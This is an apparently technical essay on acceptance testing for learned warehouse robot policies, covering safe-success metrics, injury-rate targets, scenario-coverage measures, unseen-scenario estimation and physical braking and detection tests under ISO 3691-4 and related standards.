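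Each type of failure also needs a suitable denominator. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) divides violations by the number of times they could have happened, such as unstable releases per release. Counting only violations per run would make a policy that rarely picked anything up look safe.

### How a combined success rate hides harm

In one of Luo and colleagues' simulated tasks, an arm must move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on the can. If the arm simply moves the can, the bottle falls. They call this an unsafe success, because an ordinary success check still passes the run when the can reaches the plate.

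For each trial, S is 1 if the robot completes the task and V is 1 if it violates the safety condition. The safe success rate is the average of S(1 − V), and the unsafe success rate is the average of S × V. Their sum is the ordinary success rate. In tests of four policies, robots often violated the safety condition in tasks they completed. All 97 tasks included a direct but unsafe way to finish, so unsafe successes would probably be much rarer in ordinary work. But even in uncluttered scenes, *RoboPRO* (2026) measured collision rates of 0.09 to 0.15.

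*MANIGUARD* (2026) reports how often a policy touches the relevant objects at all, as well as its violations, because measuring only violations would favour a robot that doesn't move.

Suppose two policies in the invented warehouse each complete 950 of 1,000 deliveries, a 95% success rate. Both park harmlessly when they fail, but one also hits someone's heel during 10 of its successful deliveries. A weighted score would show the difference, but it would also let extra deliveries make up for hitting people. It is better to set a minimum for deliveries and separate maximums for collisions and contacts that cause injury, and to require a policy to meet all three.

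### Targets for the invented warehouse

Suppose the buyer will tolerate one injuring contact in ten years. The robots work 2.4 million robot-hours in that time and have 24 million encounters with people, so the target is about 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ injuring contacts per robot-hour, or 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ per encounter.

The two rates are equivalent only at ten encounters per robot-hour. If the warehouse hired more pickers and encounters doubled, the per-encounter target would allow twice as many injuries, while the hourly target would not. The hourly target has a similar weakness if the fleet grows, since a fleet of 500 robots could injure someone every year and still meet it. The contract should therefore also state a limit for the whole site.

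This target is very hard to test directly. Showing with the required 95% confidence that the rate of injuring contacts is below it would take about 7.2 million robot-hours without one, or 30 years of the fleet's work. Alexander and colleagues put the limit of what testing alone can support at about 10⁻⁴ dangerous software failures per hour, and this target is 240 times stricter.

The usual way around this is to divide the target between the policy and the protective stop:

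injuring contacts per robot-hour = demands per robot-hour × probability that the stop fails to prevent an injuring contact, per demand

If the policy causes 0.02 demands on the stop per robot-hour, the stop may fail on at most 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.02, or about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, of those demands. That is one failure in 48,000 demands, which is how many demands are expected in ten years. This limit cautiously assumes that every contact the stop fails to prevent injures someone. If only one in ten of those contacts caused an injury, the stop could be allowed to fail ten times as often.

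This division makes the policy target practical to measure, because a policy at the limit would produce about ten demands in 500 robot-hours. It also helps the tester judge a supplier's other numbers. For example, Negri proposes that the robot's perception detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios, which allows 1,000 misses. If the scenarios were as hard as real demands and nothing else stopped the robot, that miss rate would be almost 1,000 times too high for the invented warehouse.

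The wording of a criterion matters as much as its numerical threshold. Negri also requires a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person, in 95% of cases. A robot that never detects the person cannot fail this requirement, so the detection requirement has to catch missed detections.

### When one cause defeats both layers

The division assumes that the stop's failure probability stays the same whichever policy it is paired with. But the stop only has to act in situations that the policy handled badly, and some of those are hard for the stop too. A person may step out from behind a rack too close for the policy to react or for the brakes to stop the robot in time. If this happened in one of every 1,000 demands, it would cause 4.8 contacts a year, or 48 in ten years, even if the stop worked in all the others.

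Now suppose an update removes 90% of the demands that the stop handles successfully but none of those in which it fails. The improved policy places about 484 demands a year on the stop instead of 4,800, but the stop now fails in about 1% of them instead of 0.1%. There would still be 4.8 contacts a year, although multiplying the new demand rate by the old failure probability would predict only about one every two years.

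*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) demonstrated this effect with a simulated car. The researchers saved five versions of a learned driving policy during training and tested each in 2,400 scenarios, with and without a separate monitor that used lidar to trigger emergency braking. In default traffic without the monitor, the second version caused 0.50 crashes per kilometre and the fifth caused 0.29. But the monitor prevented 76% of the second version's crashes and only 57% of the fifth's. With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor but 18% more often with it.

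Assuming that the monitor remained as effective as before would have understated the fifth version's average crash rate by 39%. The car was very unsafe, and Terrosi and colleagues present the results only as proof that the effect can happen. Even so, the results are enough to rule out assuming that the stop's failure probability carries over from one policy to another. The contract should apply the injury target to the whole robot and treat 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ as a design budget, which the tester checks using the kinds of demand that the policy under test causes.

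The stop's performance level can't replace that check. The level limits dangerous faults in the stop, not injuries, so a level-d stop doesn't necessarily meet the hourly injury target, even though the target falls within the range for level d. A scanner with no faults can still miss someone outside its field of view. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016) makes a similar distinction for farm robots and takes detection capability from a separate standard, IEC 61496.

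### Absolute targets or "no worse than today"

The buyer could require the robots to be no more dangerous than the trucks and workers they replace, instead of setting an absolute target of one injuring contact in ten years. Suppose, again with invented figures, that forklifts at the warehouse work 60,000 hours a year and have injured three people in ten years. Robots that injured two people over the next ten years would fail the absolute target, but rejecting them would leave workers with the more dangerous forklifts. This is the best argument for a comparative target, particularly if nobody can explain why the absolute target is one injury and not two.

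The comparison relies on few recorded injuries and depends on the choice of unit. With three recorded injuries, the 95% confidence interval for the forklifts' long-run average is about 0.6 to 8.8 injuries per ten years. A criterion of "no worse per machine-hour" would allow the robots 12 injuries in ten years, because they work four times as many hours, while "no worse per year" would allow three. A comparison also gives the most dangerous warehouses the loosest targets. And if some of the injured people were forklift drivers, total injuries could fall while people on foot faced more danger.

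An absolute target avoids these problems and treats every supplier alike, so it is the better choice for contacts that cause injury. The buyer can still compare the injuries to people on foot expected from the robots and from the forklifts at the same throughput, to check that the target is neither looser than present practice nor so strict that it keeps a more dangerous system in use. The comparison is more useful for near misses and collisions with racks, because a few weeks of forklift video may record enough of them for a reliable baseline.

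## Measuring scenario coverage

A coverage figure is the count of what the tests have exercised divided by the count of what they could have exercised. Both counts depend on how the tester sorts the operating domain into categories, so a claim of "95% coverage" can't be interpreted unless the supplier states both counts and the categories.

Suppose the supplier sorts the encounters in the invented warehouse into 3,240 types, and the 100 most common types make up 95% of encounters. Testing only those 100 types covers 95% of encounters but about 3% of encounter types. If the supplier wrote 20 requirements and tested 19 of them, it could also report 95% coverage, but of requirements rather than encounters.

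Some of the numbers suppliers offer do not measure coverage, because they have no denominator. As de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp point out in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024), kilometres driven and scenarios simulated can grow without limit, and nobody knows how many failures remain to be found. Diversity scores also lack a denominator. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) scores a set of simulated scenarios by how much the paths of the robot and the people differ between scenarios. Such a score helps compare two test suites, but it does not show how much either one leaves out.

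### Requirements and situations

The simplest measure is requirement coverage:

requirement coverage = written requirements with an adequate test ÷ all written requirements

*Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 publications on self-driving vehicles and found that researchers used this measure most. Alexander and colleagues describe a practical advantage, which is that the requirement itself defines a sufficient test, since the tester only has to trigger it and watch for long enough. But a supplier can reach 100% coverage without testing anything that the requirements leave out, like the snow in the delivery-robot example.

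Alexander and colleagues proposed situation coverage to find such gaps:

situation coverage = situations tested ÷ situations in a defined set

A situation is a starting arrangement plus rules for how the people and vehicles will move, so what happens also depends on the robot's actions. *SCALOFT* (2025) contrasts a drone flying between predefined waypoints in an underground mine with one responding to random obstacles there, and only the second counts as a situation test.

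Testers can count situations from the test plan or from recordings of the test. If they use the plan, a forklift on the map counts as covered even if it stays parked behind a wall. If they use recordings, it counts only when the robot meets it, for example by following it down an aisle. Recordings are better evidence, but they make a coverage target harder to reach because the tester can't fully control what the robot will meet.

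A tester who counts a category of situations as covered relies on what Alexander and colleagues call the uniformity hypothesis, that the robot behaves (or at least fails) the same way throughout the category. If "person standing in the aisle" includes people who are crouching, one trial with an upright dummy counts as covering both postures, although the policy may recognise only one. A list of situations, like a hazard list, is never complete, but drawing it up makes people think about floors, loads and traffic.

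### Parameter bins

Walking speed is continuous, so the tester divides it into bins, and the width of the bins affects the measured coverage. Three trials at different speeds can cover 100% of the bins if there are three, but only 10% if there are thirty.

Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026), in *RoboVAST*, define coverage for mobile robots this way:

coverage = concrete scenarios tested ÷ valid concrete scenarios × 100%

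A concrete scenario has a value for every parameter, and it is valid if that combination can occur. A scenario is invalid, for example, if obstacles block every route to the goal. Pasch and colleagues simulated a small indoor robot, running a conventional navigation program, in 5,480 scenarios on five maps, with 20 runs of each. Most failures happened at corners, in doorways and near walls. Few happened in open areas or straight corridors, even where many routes passed through them. A warehouse tester should therefore make doorways and rack ends separate categories, since trials could fill every bin for speed and path length without including a doorway.

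The numerator should also exclude any scenario in which every run failed at the start, because the robot's navigation was never tested there. Twenty runs of each of 5,480 scenarios would make 109,600 runs, but the successes and failures that Pasch and colleagues report add up to 89,739. They left out runs in which the robot failed to start, which is reasonable for judging navigation and probably explains most of the difference.

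Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, handle this by separating the conditions that a tester requests from those that occur and those that yield valid evidence. They developed the method for driving simulators that generate traffic with a learned model, where a request for a pedestrian on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with only cars. The stricter figure is:

valid coverage = requested bins with valid evidence ÷ requested bins

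In one experiment, the simulator fully produced 304 of the 360 requested scenarios and only partly produced the other 56. Physical test courses have the same problem. If a moving dummy starts two seconds late, the robot may already have passed, in which case the test doesn't include the requested crossing.

### Combinations of conditions

A policy may cope with dim light and with a crouching person, but not with both at once. For the invented warehouse, suppose the tester chooses six factors:

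| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Aisle width | narrow, standard, wide |
| Light | bright, dim, dark, glare from a dock door |
| Floor | dry, dusty, damp |
| Person | standing, crouching, approaching, walking away, crossing, stepping out from behind a rack |
| Load | none, full pallet, overhanging pallet |
| Other traffic | none, robot ahead, oncoming robot, forklift, parked dolly |

There are 3 × 4 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 5 = 3,240 combinations. At five minutes per trial, trying each one once would take 270 hours. Combinatorial testing saves time by covering every combination of a few factors instead of all six:

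t-way coverage = combinations of t values tested ÷ all possible combinations of t values

Each of the t values comes from a different factor. With t = 2, the measure is called pairwise coverage. Multiplying the number of values for each pair of factors and adding the products gives 3×4 + 3×3 + … + 3×5 = 236 pairs of values. A single trial covers 15 of them, one for each pair of factors. Covering all 236 takes at least 30 trials, because the six kinds of person and five kinds of traffic form 30 pairs and each trial can include only one of those. Here, 30 well-chosen trials are also enough, and they take two and a half hours.

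| What the tester counts | Total | Fewest trials for full coverage | Share that 30 trials can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 24 | 6 | 100% |
| Pairs | 236 | 30 | 100% |
| Triples | 1,218 | at least 120 | at most 49% |
| Full combinations | 3,240 | 3,240 | 0.9% |

A supplier can therefore truthfully claim 100% pairwise coverage after testing only about 1% of the combinations. Suppose the policy fails only when a person crouches in dim light beside an overhanging pallet. The suite includes every pair of those three conditions but may never include all three together.

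Pairwise testing makes sense if one or two conditions are enough to cause most failures. That assumption is less safe for a learned policy, which combines all its inputs in ways nobody designed. But Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, report that coverage arguments in automated driving usually deal with one factor at a time, or at most with interactions of two or three. For the warehouse, a sensible compromise would be to cover all pairs of factors, then all triples of the factors that the hazard analysis links to injury.

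Coverage totals should exclude impossible combinations. If a narrow aisle has no room for an oncoming robot, the tester can remove one pair and 216 full combinations, which leaves 235 pairs and 3,024 full combinations. But each exclusion makes 100% coverage easier to reach without another trial, so the supplier should list every exclusion and give the reason for it.

### Relations between people, vehicles and objects

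Fixed factors are awkward when the number of people and vehicles changes from one encounter to the next. Mühlenstädt and Bause represent a traffic scene as a graph instead. Each vehicle or pedestrian is a node, and an edge records whether one is ahead of, behind, beside or opposite another, based on a second graph of the road's lanes. They then search the scenes for small patterns drawn by hand, such as two cars in one lane with a third beside them. The measure is roughly:

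graph coverage = people and vehicles that fit a listed pattern ÷ all people and vehicles in the scenes

The graph handles crowded scenes well but leaves out a lot of detail. In Mühlenstädt and Bause's settings, one car can count as "ahead" of another at up to 100 metres. With the same threshold in a warehouse test, a worker 1 metre in front of the robot could count the same as one 10 metres away. They also focus on single moments, so a worker about to step out looks the same as one who will stay put. As an alternative to fixed patterns, they train a separate network to place similar scenes close together, which helps find clusters and unusual scenes but does not by itself provide a denominator for coverage.

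Mühlenstädt and Bause, de Gelder and colleagues, and Cui and colleagues designed their measures for road vehicles. The formulas work elsewhere, but the categories have to change.

| On the road | For a warehouse vehicle | For an arm and gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes and junctions | Aisles, crossings, dock doors, and racks that block the view | Shelves and bins, and which object rests on, leans against or sits inside another |
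| Cars that mostly follow lanes | Workers who turn back, crouch or step between racks; forklifts; other robots | Neighbouring objects, or a worker's hand reaching in |
| The vehicle's own speed | Speed, and the load's weight, height and overhang | The object's weight, stiffness and wrapping, and the gripper's position and angle |
| Traffic density | Robots per zone, queues and network delay | Clutter, and the order in which objects must move |

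The fleet needs its own scenario categories because some failures involve several robots. Four robots can block one another at a crossing even if each passes every single-robot test. *SCOUT* lists a measure that may need less adaptation.

*SCOUT* (2025), a paper on coverage for automated driving, describes PhysCov as a measure that combines a vehicle's motion with its sensor readings to estimate the area the vehicle could affect. A warehouse robot also has such an area, even where there are no lanes.

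A tester cannot try grasping every product in a warehouse that stocks 20,000, and has to group them instead by properties such as size, weight and stiffness. The uniformity hypothesis, that the policy will perform the same on every product in a group, can then easily be wrong. For example, two cartons of the same size and weight would be grouped together, but a loose flap on one could make the grasp fail.

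### Weighting by how often a scenario occurs

None of the formulas so far distinguishes an everyday encounter from one that happens once a decade. Weighted coverage does:

weighted coverage = sum of the probabilities of all tested categories

The probabilities usually come from logs, but multiplying the frequencies of single factors can badly misestimate how often they occur together. If 10% of encounters happen in dim aisles and 10% involve forklifts, multiplying gives 1% for the combination. But if the forklifts work only at the dim end of the building, the true figure is 10%. Wiesbrock, whose worked example is an automatic train, asks the modeller to specify how common each condition is and how the conditions depend on one another, then computes the joint probabilities.

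Combinatorial suites do not reflect these frequencies, so Wiesbrock objects to using them to support claims about the overall success rate. In the 30-trial suite, a person steps out from behind a rack in five trials, or 17%, however rarely that happens in service.

Weighting has the opposite weakness of giving rare dangers almost no influence. At 99.9% weighted coverage, the invented warehouse would still have 2,400 encounters a year of untested types, and the buyer tolerates only one injuring contact in ten years. One remedy is to multiply each probability by a number for severity, as Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) do in *Blind-Spot Mass*. Somebody has to choose those numbers, so the supplier should also report the unweighted figure.

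The logs themselves may have gaps. De Gelder and colleagues measure this in two ways. For the first, they label recorded scenarios with tags such as "slower vehicle" and check how often each tag appears in each scenario category:

tag coverage = average of min(n, N) ÷ n over all pairings of a tag and a category

For each pairing, N is the number of recorded scenarios and n is the number the tester wants. In more than 40,000 kilometres of German motorway traffic, every pairing had at least 10 scenarios, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. Coverage fell below 100% with all the tags included and n = 100.

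Their second measure is the share of recorded time that fits at least one category. Ten categories covered about 75% of the time. Adding an eleventh, "no leading vehicle", would have raised coverage to 100% without any new data. That is harmless if the road was empty, but a category called "anything else" would also have raised coverage to 100%.

### Estimating what the log has not yet seen

A log can also help to estimate how often encounters of entirely new types will occur. The method goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). The Good-Turing estimate is:

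probability that the next encounter is of an unseen type ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here n is the number of logged encounters and f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. If 12 types appear once in 2,000 encounters from the invented warehouse, the estimate is 12 ÷ 2,000, or 0.6%. This works because when we remove one encounter from the log at random, its type is new to the remaining 1,999 only if it appeared once in the full log, which is true of 12 of the 2,000 encounters.

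At 2.4 million encounters a year, 0.6% is 14,400 encounters of types missing from the log. This estimate is rough, because a count of 12 is compatible with a long-run average of about 6 to 21, or 0.3% to 1%. The method's systematic error is less of a concern, since *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The estimate is only a total, so it doesn't identify the missing types or show whether any are dangerous.

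The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent draws from one fixed mix. Warehouse logs easily violate this. With all 50 robots running, 2,000 encounters take only four hours, so the whole log could come from one quiet afternoon. Encounters also come in clusters. If a sack splits and workers spend an hour sweeping around it, the robots may record that rare type of encounter 15 times. It then no longer counts towards f₁, and the estimate is too low. Drawing the 2,000 encounters at random from several months of logs would reduce both problems.

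The assumption does not hold at a new site, because the mix of encounters is different. If one encounter in ten there involved a worker on a ladder, and the old site had no ladders, the estimate from the old log would still be 0.6%. The supplier can use the old log to plan tests, but the buyer needs a log from the new site to estimate what is missing.

The estimate also depends on how encounters are divided into categories. It is 100% if every encounter counts as its own type, because f₁ then equals n, and zero if all encounters count as "robot meets person". In Pal and colleagues' data from wearable motion sensors, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the type of activity split 14 categories into 78 and raised the share of probability in categories with too few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability fell in categories with fewer than five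 examples. They computed these shares from observed frequencies, which give unseen categories a probability of zero, so the 95% mainly reflects how finely they divided the data.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, apply the idea to failures. They estimate the chance that the next run will produce a kind of failure testing has not yet revealed, and calculate an upper bound on that chance after every run. The tester can stop as soon as the bound falls below a chosen limit, such as 0.1%, with at least 95% confidence that the true chance is also below the limit. An ordinary confidence bound doesn't allow this, because testers who check it repeatedly and stop the first time it is low enough are more likely to stop on a result that is low by luck.

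Li and colleagues tried the method on records of coding agents, not robots. The basic version needs independent runs drawn from the mix of scenarios expected in service. An extension allows a different test mix only if the difference is known, so it would not make a log from another site usable. Their bound leaves out failures that testing has already found, since developers can often fix these or plan for them. Leaving them out is optimistic for a learned policy, because retraining to fix one failure can bring back another.

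### Coverage inside the network

Instead of sorting the outside world into categories, a tester can look at which parts of the network the tests activate:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates ÷ all neurons

Neuron coverage imitates a common check on ordinary software, that testers have run every line of code. Wiesbrock describes variants that also account for how strongly a neuron responds, or how simple features combine into complex ones. He accepts that such tests can point to systematic errors, but not that they show whether a system is good enough for its intended use.

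Neuron coverage is a weak analogy to code coverage, because an inactive neuron usually has no purpose that anyone can name. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated test inputs to raise neuron coverage. The resulting tests found fewer defects, and the inputs looked less natural. A robot policy might behave differently, but a supplier that relies on neuron coverage should have to show that the measure predicts failures of that policy.

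Latent features, the internal summaries that a network computes from its inputs, seem more useful. A tester can cluster the features from field data and check which clusters contain no tests. This may reveal conditions that the robot regularly meets but the test course lacks. But if the policy mistakes a crouching worker for a box, both may fall in the same cluster, and trials with boxes would then appear to cover the worker. Retraining also changes the features, so coverage percentages for two versions of a policy are not comparable. Latent features can add to a list of external conditions but should not replace it.

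### Does coverage find faults?

The main objection to coverage is that it measures which situations were tested, not whether the robot behaved correctly in them. A robot could hit the dummy in all 30 pairwise trials and still achieve 100% pairwise coverage. Even passing the tests may mean little, because, as Alexander and colleagues warn, a suite can satisfy a situation measure with a patchwork of tests that each include one required element but are otherwise easy.

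Running a scenario only once can also miss failures that occur some of the time. If a robot fails in one run out of ten, a single run misses the problem 90% of the time. In Pasch and colleagues' safety tests, 94% of the failed runs came from scenarios in which all 20 runs failed, so one run of each would have been enough to find them. In their tests with degraded sensors, the share was only 33%.

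Experiments disagree on whether coverage helps find faults. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) sorted road maps into 216 categories (6 × 6 × 6) using three distances, such as the distance from the car's start to its target. They planted seven faults in the car's software and compared random tests with tests that each had to cover a new category. The coverage-guided tests did only very slightly better. The faults were fairly easy to trigger. Hawkins and Alexander also chose the distances mainly because they were easy to implement, so better categories might have helped more.

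*Targeting the Right Situations* (Proma, 2026) reports a much larger benefit for a simulated mine drone. Expert rules gave each situation a risk score based on conditions such as light and tunnel width, and Proma tested only the high-risk situations. In ten runs on each of five faulty versions of the software, these tests detected the fault 48 times out of 50, compared with 12 out of 50 for random tests. The experiment is small, and Proma gives no results for the unmodified software in the same situations, so some detections may reflect how hard the situations were. Because the tests left out low-risk situations, the benefit came from selecting situations by risk rather than from broader coverage.

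Tests that find more faults can even have lower coverage. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, simulated pedestrians who stepped into the path of a car. When there were only a few pedestrians, those with more decision-making ability produced more useful tests but lower situation coverage, partly because each test ended as soon as a pedestrian created an avoidable collision, which left less time to reach new situations.

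Alexander and colleagues reply that anyone who calls a set of tests adequate is already claiming that it includes enough situations, and that a measure lets others check this claim. I find this convincing when the measure is used to find untested situations. If a supplier's log contains no trial with glare from a dock door, the buyer has a specific reason to ask for more tests, even if the robot has passed every test so far.

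The case for using coverage to decide when to stop testing is weaker. Cui and colleagues propose stopping when recent runs add little new coverage and few new kinds of valid failure, the failure rate is known precisely enough, and no required category is empty. This is better than stopping when the budget runs out. But new coverage and new kinds of failure also become rare when a test generator keeps producing similar scenes, and the tester chooses all the thresholds. Li and colleagues' rule has a statistical guarantee, but only under its sampling assumptions.

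Low coverage is therefore a good reason to delay acceptance, but high coverage alone does not justify it. The buyer should ask for the results in each category alongside the coverage figure. Testers can also check the uniformity hypothesis by running several different trials within one category. If the robot passes with a tall worker and fails with a short one, the category is too broad and the testers should split it.

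### What a coverage claim must state

For another tester to be able to check it, a coverage claim should state:

- the version of the policy and the operating domain to which the claim applies
- the formula, with the numerator and denominator as counts as well as a percentage
- every factor, value and bin limit, who chose them, and whether they did so before the trials
- whether the figure refers to single values, pairs, triples or full combinations
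- the combinations excluded as impossible, with reasons
- what makes a category count as covered, including the number of valid trials, the evidence that the requested condition occurred, and the rule for discarding trials
- the source of any weights, including the site, dates and sampling method of the logs
- the estimated share of unseen types, with n, f₁ and the rule for deciding when two encounters are of the same type
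- the categories that remain untested, and the passes and failures in each of the others

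## Physical tests of detection, driving and handling

The tester starts with the parts of the robot that every later result depends on. The first test measures braking under scripted commands, without the policy. The tester then checks the scanner and the protective stop, then driving under the policy, and finally picking and placing. If the robot needs 2.4 metres to stop instead of the 1.7 the supplier promised, the protective field has to grow, and the robot will then stop for people it used to pass. The tester would have to repeat any earlier driving trials.

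Each result applies only to the state of the robot and the building during the test, so the tester records the policy version, scanner settings, load, tyre wear, floor, light and temperature. According to TÜV Rheinland, ISO 3691-4:2020 treats 5 °C as the lowest normal indoor temperature. A loading dock may be colder in winter and would then need an additional assessment.

### Braking distance

In a braking test, the robot drives straight ahead at a set speed until a test object enters the protective field. The tester measures how far the robot travels from that moment until it stands still. The expected distance is:

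stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the combined reaction time of the scanner, safety controller and brakes, and a is the deceleration. In the invented warehouse, t is 0.2 seconds, and a is 1.5 metres per second squared on a dry floor and 1.0 on a damp one.

| Speed | Floor | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | dry | 0.20 m | 0.33 m | 0.53 m |
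| 2.0 m/s | dry | 0.40 m | 1.33 m | 1.73 m |
| 2.0 m/s | damp | 0.40 m | 2.00 m | 2.40 m |

Doubling the speed more than triples the stopping distance, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The robot passes if the longest measured stopping distance, plus an allowance for measurement error, is shorter than the protective field at that speed. With a 2-metre field, the robot would pass on the dry floor but fail on the damp one.

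The tester repeats the runs with the heaviest permitted load and with no load, since an empty robot puts less weight on its wheels and may skid. The tester also watches tall loads, because braking hard enough to protect a person could tip them over.

Loads also complicate the measurement, because ISO 3691-4 defines a truck's path as the whole area it sweeps with its load and any trailer, and its speed as the speed of its fastest-moving point. Suppose a robot drives at 1.0 metre per second while turning at 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per second, and one corner of its pallet sticks out 0.8 metres to the side, away from the turn. That corner moves forward at 1.8 metres per second. A tester who measures only from the front bumper, on a straight line, would miss both the extra width and the extra speed.

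These distances assume the person stands still. The robot takes 1.53 seconds to stop from 2.0 metres per second on the dry floor. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.45 metres in that time, so the robot would have to start reacting 4.2 metres away to stop before they meet. The ISO standard does not require this, but the buyer can add it to the contract as a separate test.

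### Test pieces, positions and speeds

TÜV Rheinland points out that ISO 3691-4 requires a truck to stop before contact, so the tester has to assess the brakes together with the scanner that detects people. The older European standard, EN 1525, only required the truck to generate a signal that enabled the brakes to stop it. The detection tests are in clause 5.2 of ISO 3691-4, and the tester should take the test pieces, positions, speeds and loads from that clause, in the edition that the contract names.

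The American standard for driverless vehicles, ANSI/ITSDF B56.5, shows how such a test works. Marvel and Bostelman, in *Towards Mobile Manipulator Safety Standards*, describe its test pieces as of spring 2013, in their work for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST):

- an upright cylinder, 70 millimetres across and 400 long, which represents a lower leg
- a horizontal cylinder, 200 millimetres across and 600 long, which represents a person lying down
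- a flat plate, 500 millimetres square, which represents highly reflective material

EN 1525 used the same two cylinders but not the plate. The tester places each test piece at the vehicle's safe stopping distance, in the middle and at the left and right edges of the vehicle's path, at 0 and 45 degrees to the direction of travel. ASTM, the American organisation whose committee F45 writes test methods for driverless industrial vehicles, adds that the 2012 edition of B56.5 specifies tests at 50% and 100% of rated speed.

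Turning an upright cylinder makes no difference, so it needs 3 positions × 2 speeds = 6 set-ups. The other two pieces need 2 angles × 3 positions × 2 speeds = 12 each. That makes 30 set-ups, or 60 if the tester runs each one with and without a load. The edge positions matter most for a robot that carries wide pallets, since a scanner field only as wide as the robot can leave the ends of the pallet unprotected.

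Industrial robot arms have a different test piece, whose diameter depends on the height H of the detection zone. Marvel and Bostelman give the formula from ISO 13855:

detection capability = H ÷ 15 + 50 millimetres

At a height of 300 millimetres, the formula gives 70 millimetres, the diameter of the leg cylinder. At 1,000 millimetres, about waist height, it gives 117 millimetres, so a scanner could satisfy the formula there and still miss a wrist.

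### When a person appears too late to stop

Some people appear closer than the stopping distance, and no scanner or brake can then prevent contact. ASTM still expects the vehicle to slow down as early as possible. Its method F3265 deals with this case, and draws on experiments in which the vehicle and the test piece were both moving. The useful result is the speed left at contact:

contact speed = √(v² − 2a(D − v × t))

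D is the distance between the robot and the person when the person appears. If someone in the invented warehouse steps out from behind a rack 1 metre ahead of a robot travelling at 2.0 metres per second, the robot covers 0.4 metres before the brakes act, brakes over the remaining 0.6 metres, and hits the person at about 1.5 metres per second. If the policy had already slowed the robot to 1.4 metres per second for the corner, it would have stopped after 0.93 metres, before reaching the person.

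Whether the same scanner and brakes stop the robot in time depends on how fast it reaches the corner, so a tester should run this test twice. One run uses a scripted speed to show what the protective stop can do. In the other, the policy drives, which shows whether the robot reaches the corner slowly enough for the stop to work.

### What a horizontal scan misses

Many safety scanners sweep a laser beam through a single horizontal plane, often near the floor. The scanner detects whatever crosses that plane, which for a standing person is usually the legs. It misses any object that lies entirely above or below the plane, however large.

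The test for a person lying down uses a horizontal cylinder 200 millimetres across, so a scanning plane 190 millimetres above the floor only just crosses it, and one at 210 millimetres passes over it. A real person can be harder to detect. If someone has fallen with an arm stretched towards the robot, their hand is only a few centimetres high, and the scanner may pass over the hand and arm and detect the shoulder too late.

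| What the robot meets | Why a low horizontal scan misses it | A physical test |
|---|---|---|
| A load overhanging a shelf or another robot | The plane passes underneath | Hang a padded board at several heights across the route |
| Raised forks on a parked forklift | The plane may meet the wheels, well behind the fork tips | Approach the tips from the front and the side |
| A person lying down | An arm or lower leg may lie below the plane | Lay a jointed dummy across the route with its arm towards the robot |
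| A person carrying a long box | The scanner measures the distance to the legs, not the end of the box | Move a dummy with a long tube towards the robot |
| A person behind a rack | The rack blocks the beam | Release a dummy at set distances from the rack end |

According to Marvel and Bostelman, one hazard that neither the vehicle standards nor the robot-arm standards covered in 2013 was a person carrying a large load into the vehicle's path. They suggest treating the load as an extension of the person. This requirement is easy to write into a test, but a vehicle can't meet it using a single-plane scan.

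Sensors that measure in three dimensions would help detect forks and overhanging loads. MHL News' *AGVs and Forklifts Gaining Sight for Safety* argued for adding safety-rated 3D sensors to guided vehicles. According to Marvel and Bostelman, the vehicle standards in 2013 allowed three-dimensional sensing for obstacles but had no performance requirements or test methods for it. A buyer offered such a sensor today should therefore ask which standard the supplier used to test it.

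*Development of Standard Test Methods for Unmanned and Manned Industrial Vehicles*, by Bostelman, Norcross and colleagues, describes work on tests for people who enter, or may be about to enter, a vehicle's path. No sensor on the robot can detect anything through a full rack. At a blind corner, the remedies are a lower speed limit, a sensor fixed to the building, or a barrier that keeps people away from the corner. The tester must also test the remedy.

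A learned policy with a camera may detect raised forks that the scanner misses. If the risk assessment relies on that detection, the policy performs a safety function, and a few successful runs past a parked forklift are far too little evidence to validate it.

### Test pieces unlike people

A scanner detects that something has entered its field but cannot tell whether it is a person. Marvel and Bostelman note that the tests in both groups of standards are not specific to humans either. This does little harm when testing a laser scanner, because a cylinder of the right size and reflectivity is a fair substitute for a leg.

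Using a grey cylinder in place of a person is a serious weakness when testing a learned person detector, or a policy that treats people differently from boxes. The network may classify the cylinder as a post, so a robot that works well around people could fail the test. A robot could also pass because it stops for anything upright, then drive into a kneeling worker. *Safety and Performance Standard Developments for Automated Guided Vehicles* (Bostelman, Hong and Eastman) reports that the B56.5 committee considered adding a test piece in human form.

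For the invented warehouse, a better set would include dummies of different heights, dressed in the site's own work clothes and yellow vests, standing, kneeling, bending into a rack and seen from behind. Even a good dummy does not shift its weight or turn its head before it steps forward, and a policy may have learned to react to such cues. To check this, the tester can have people walk past while the robot's motors are off and compare the network's detections of them with its detections of the dummies.

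### How Amazon's Proteus was tested

Proteus is an Amazon robot that moves carts around warehouses, on the same floor as workers. Fennec Engineering's *Things that never happen keep happening* (2026) describes how Amazon Robotics tested the robot's perception. Fennec sells the automated test cells that replaced Amazon's manual tests, so it has an interest in making the manual tests look slow and inaccurate.

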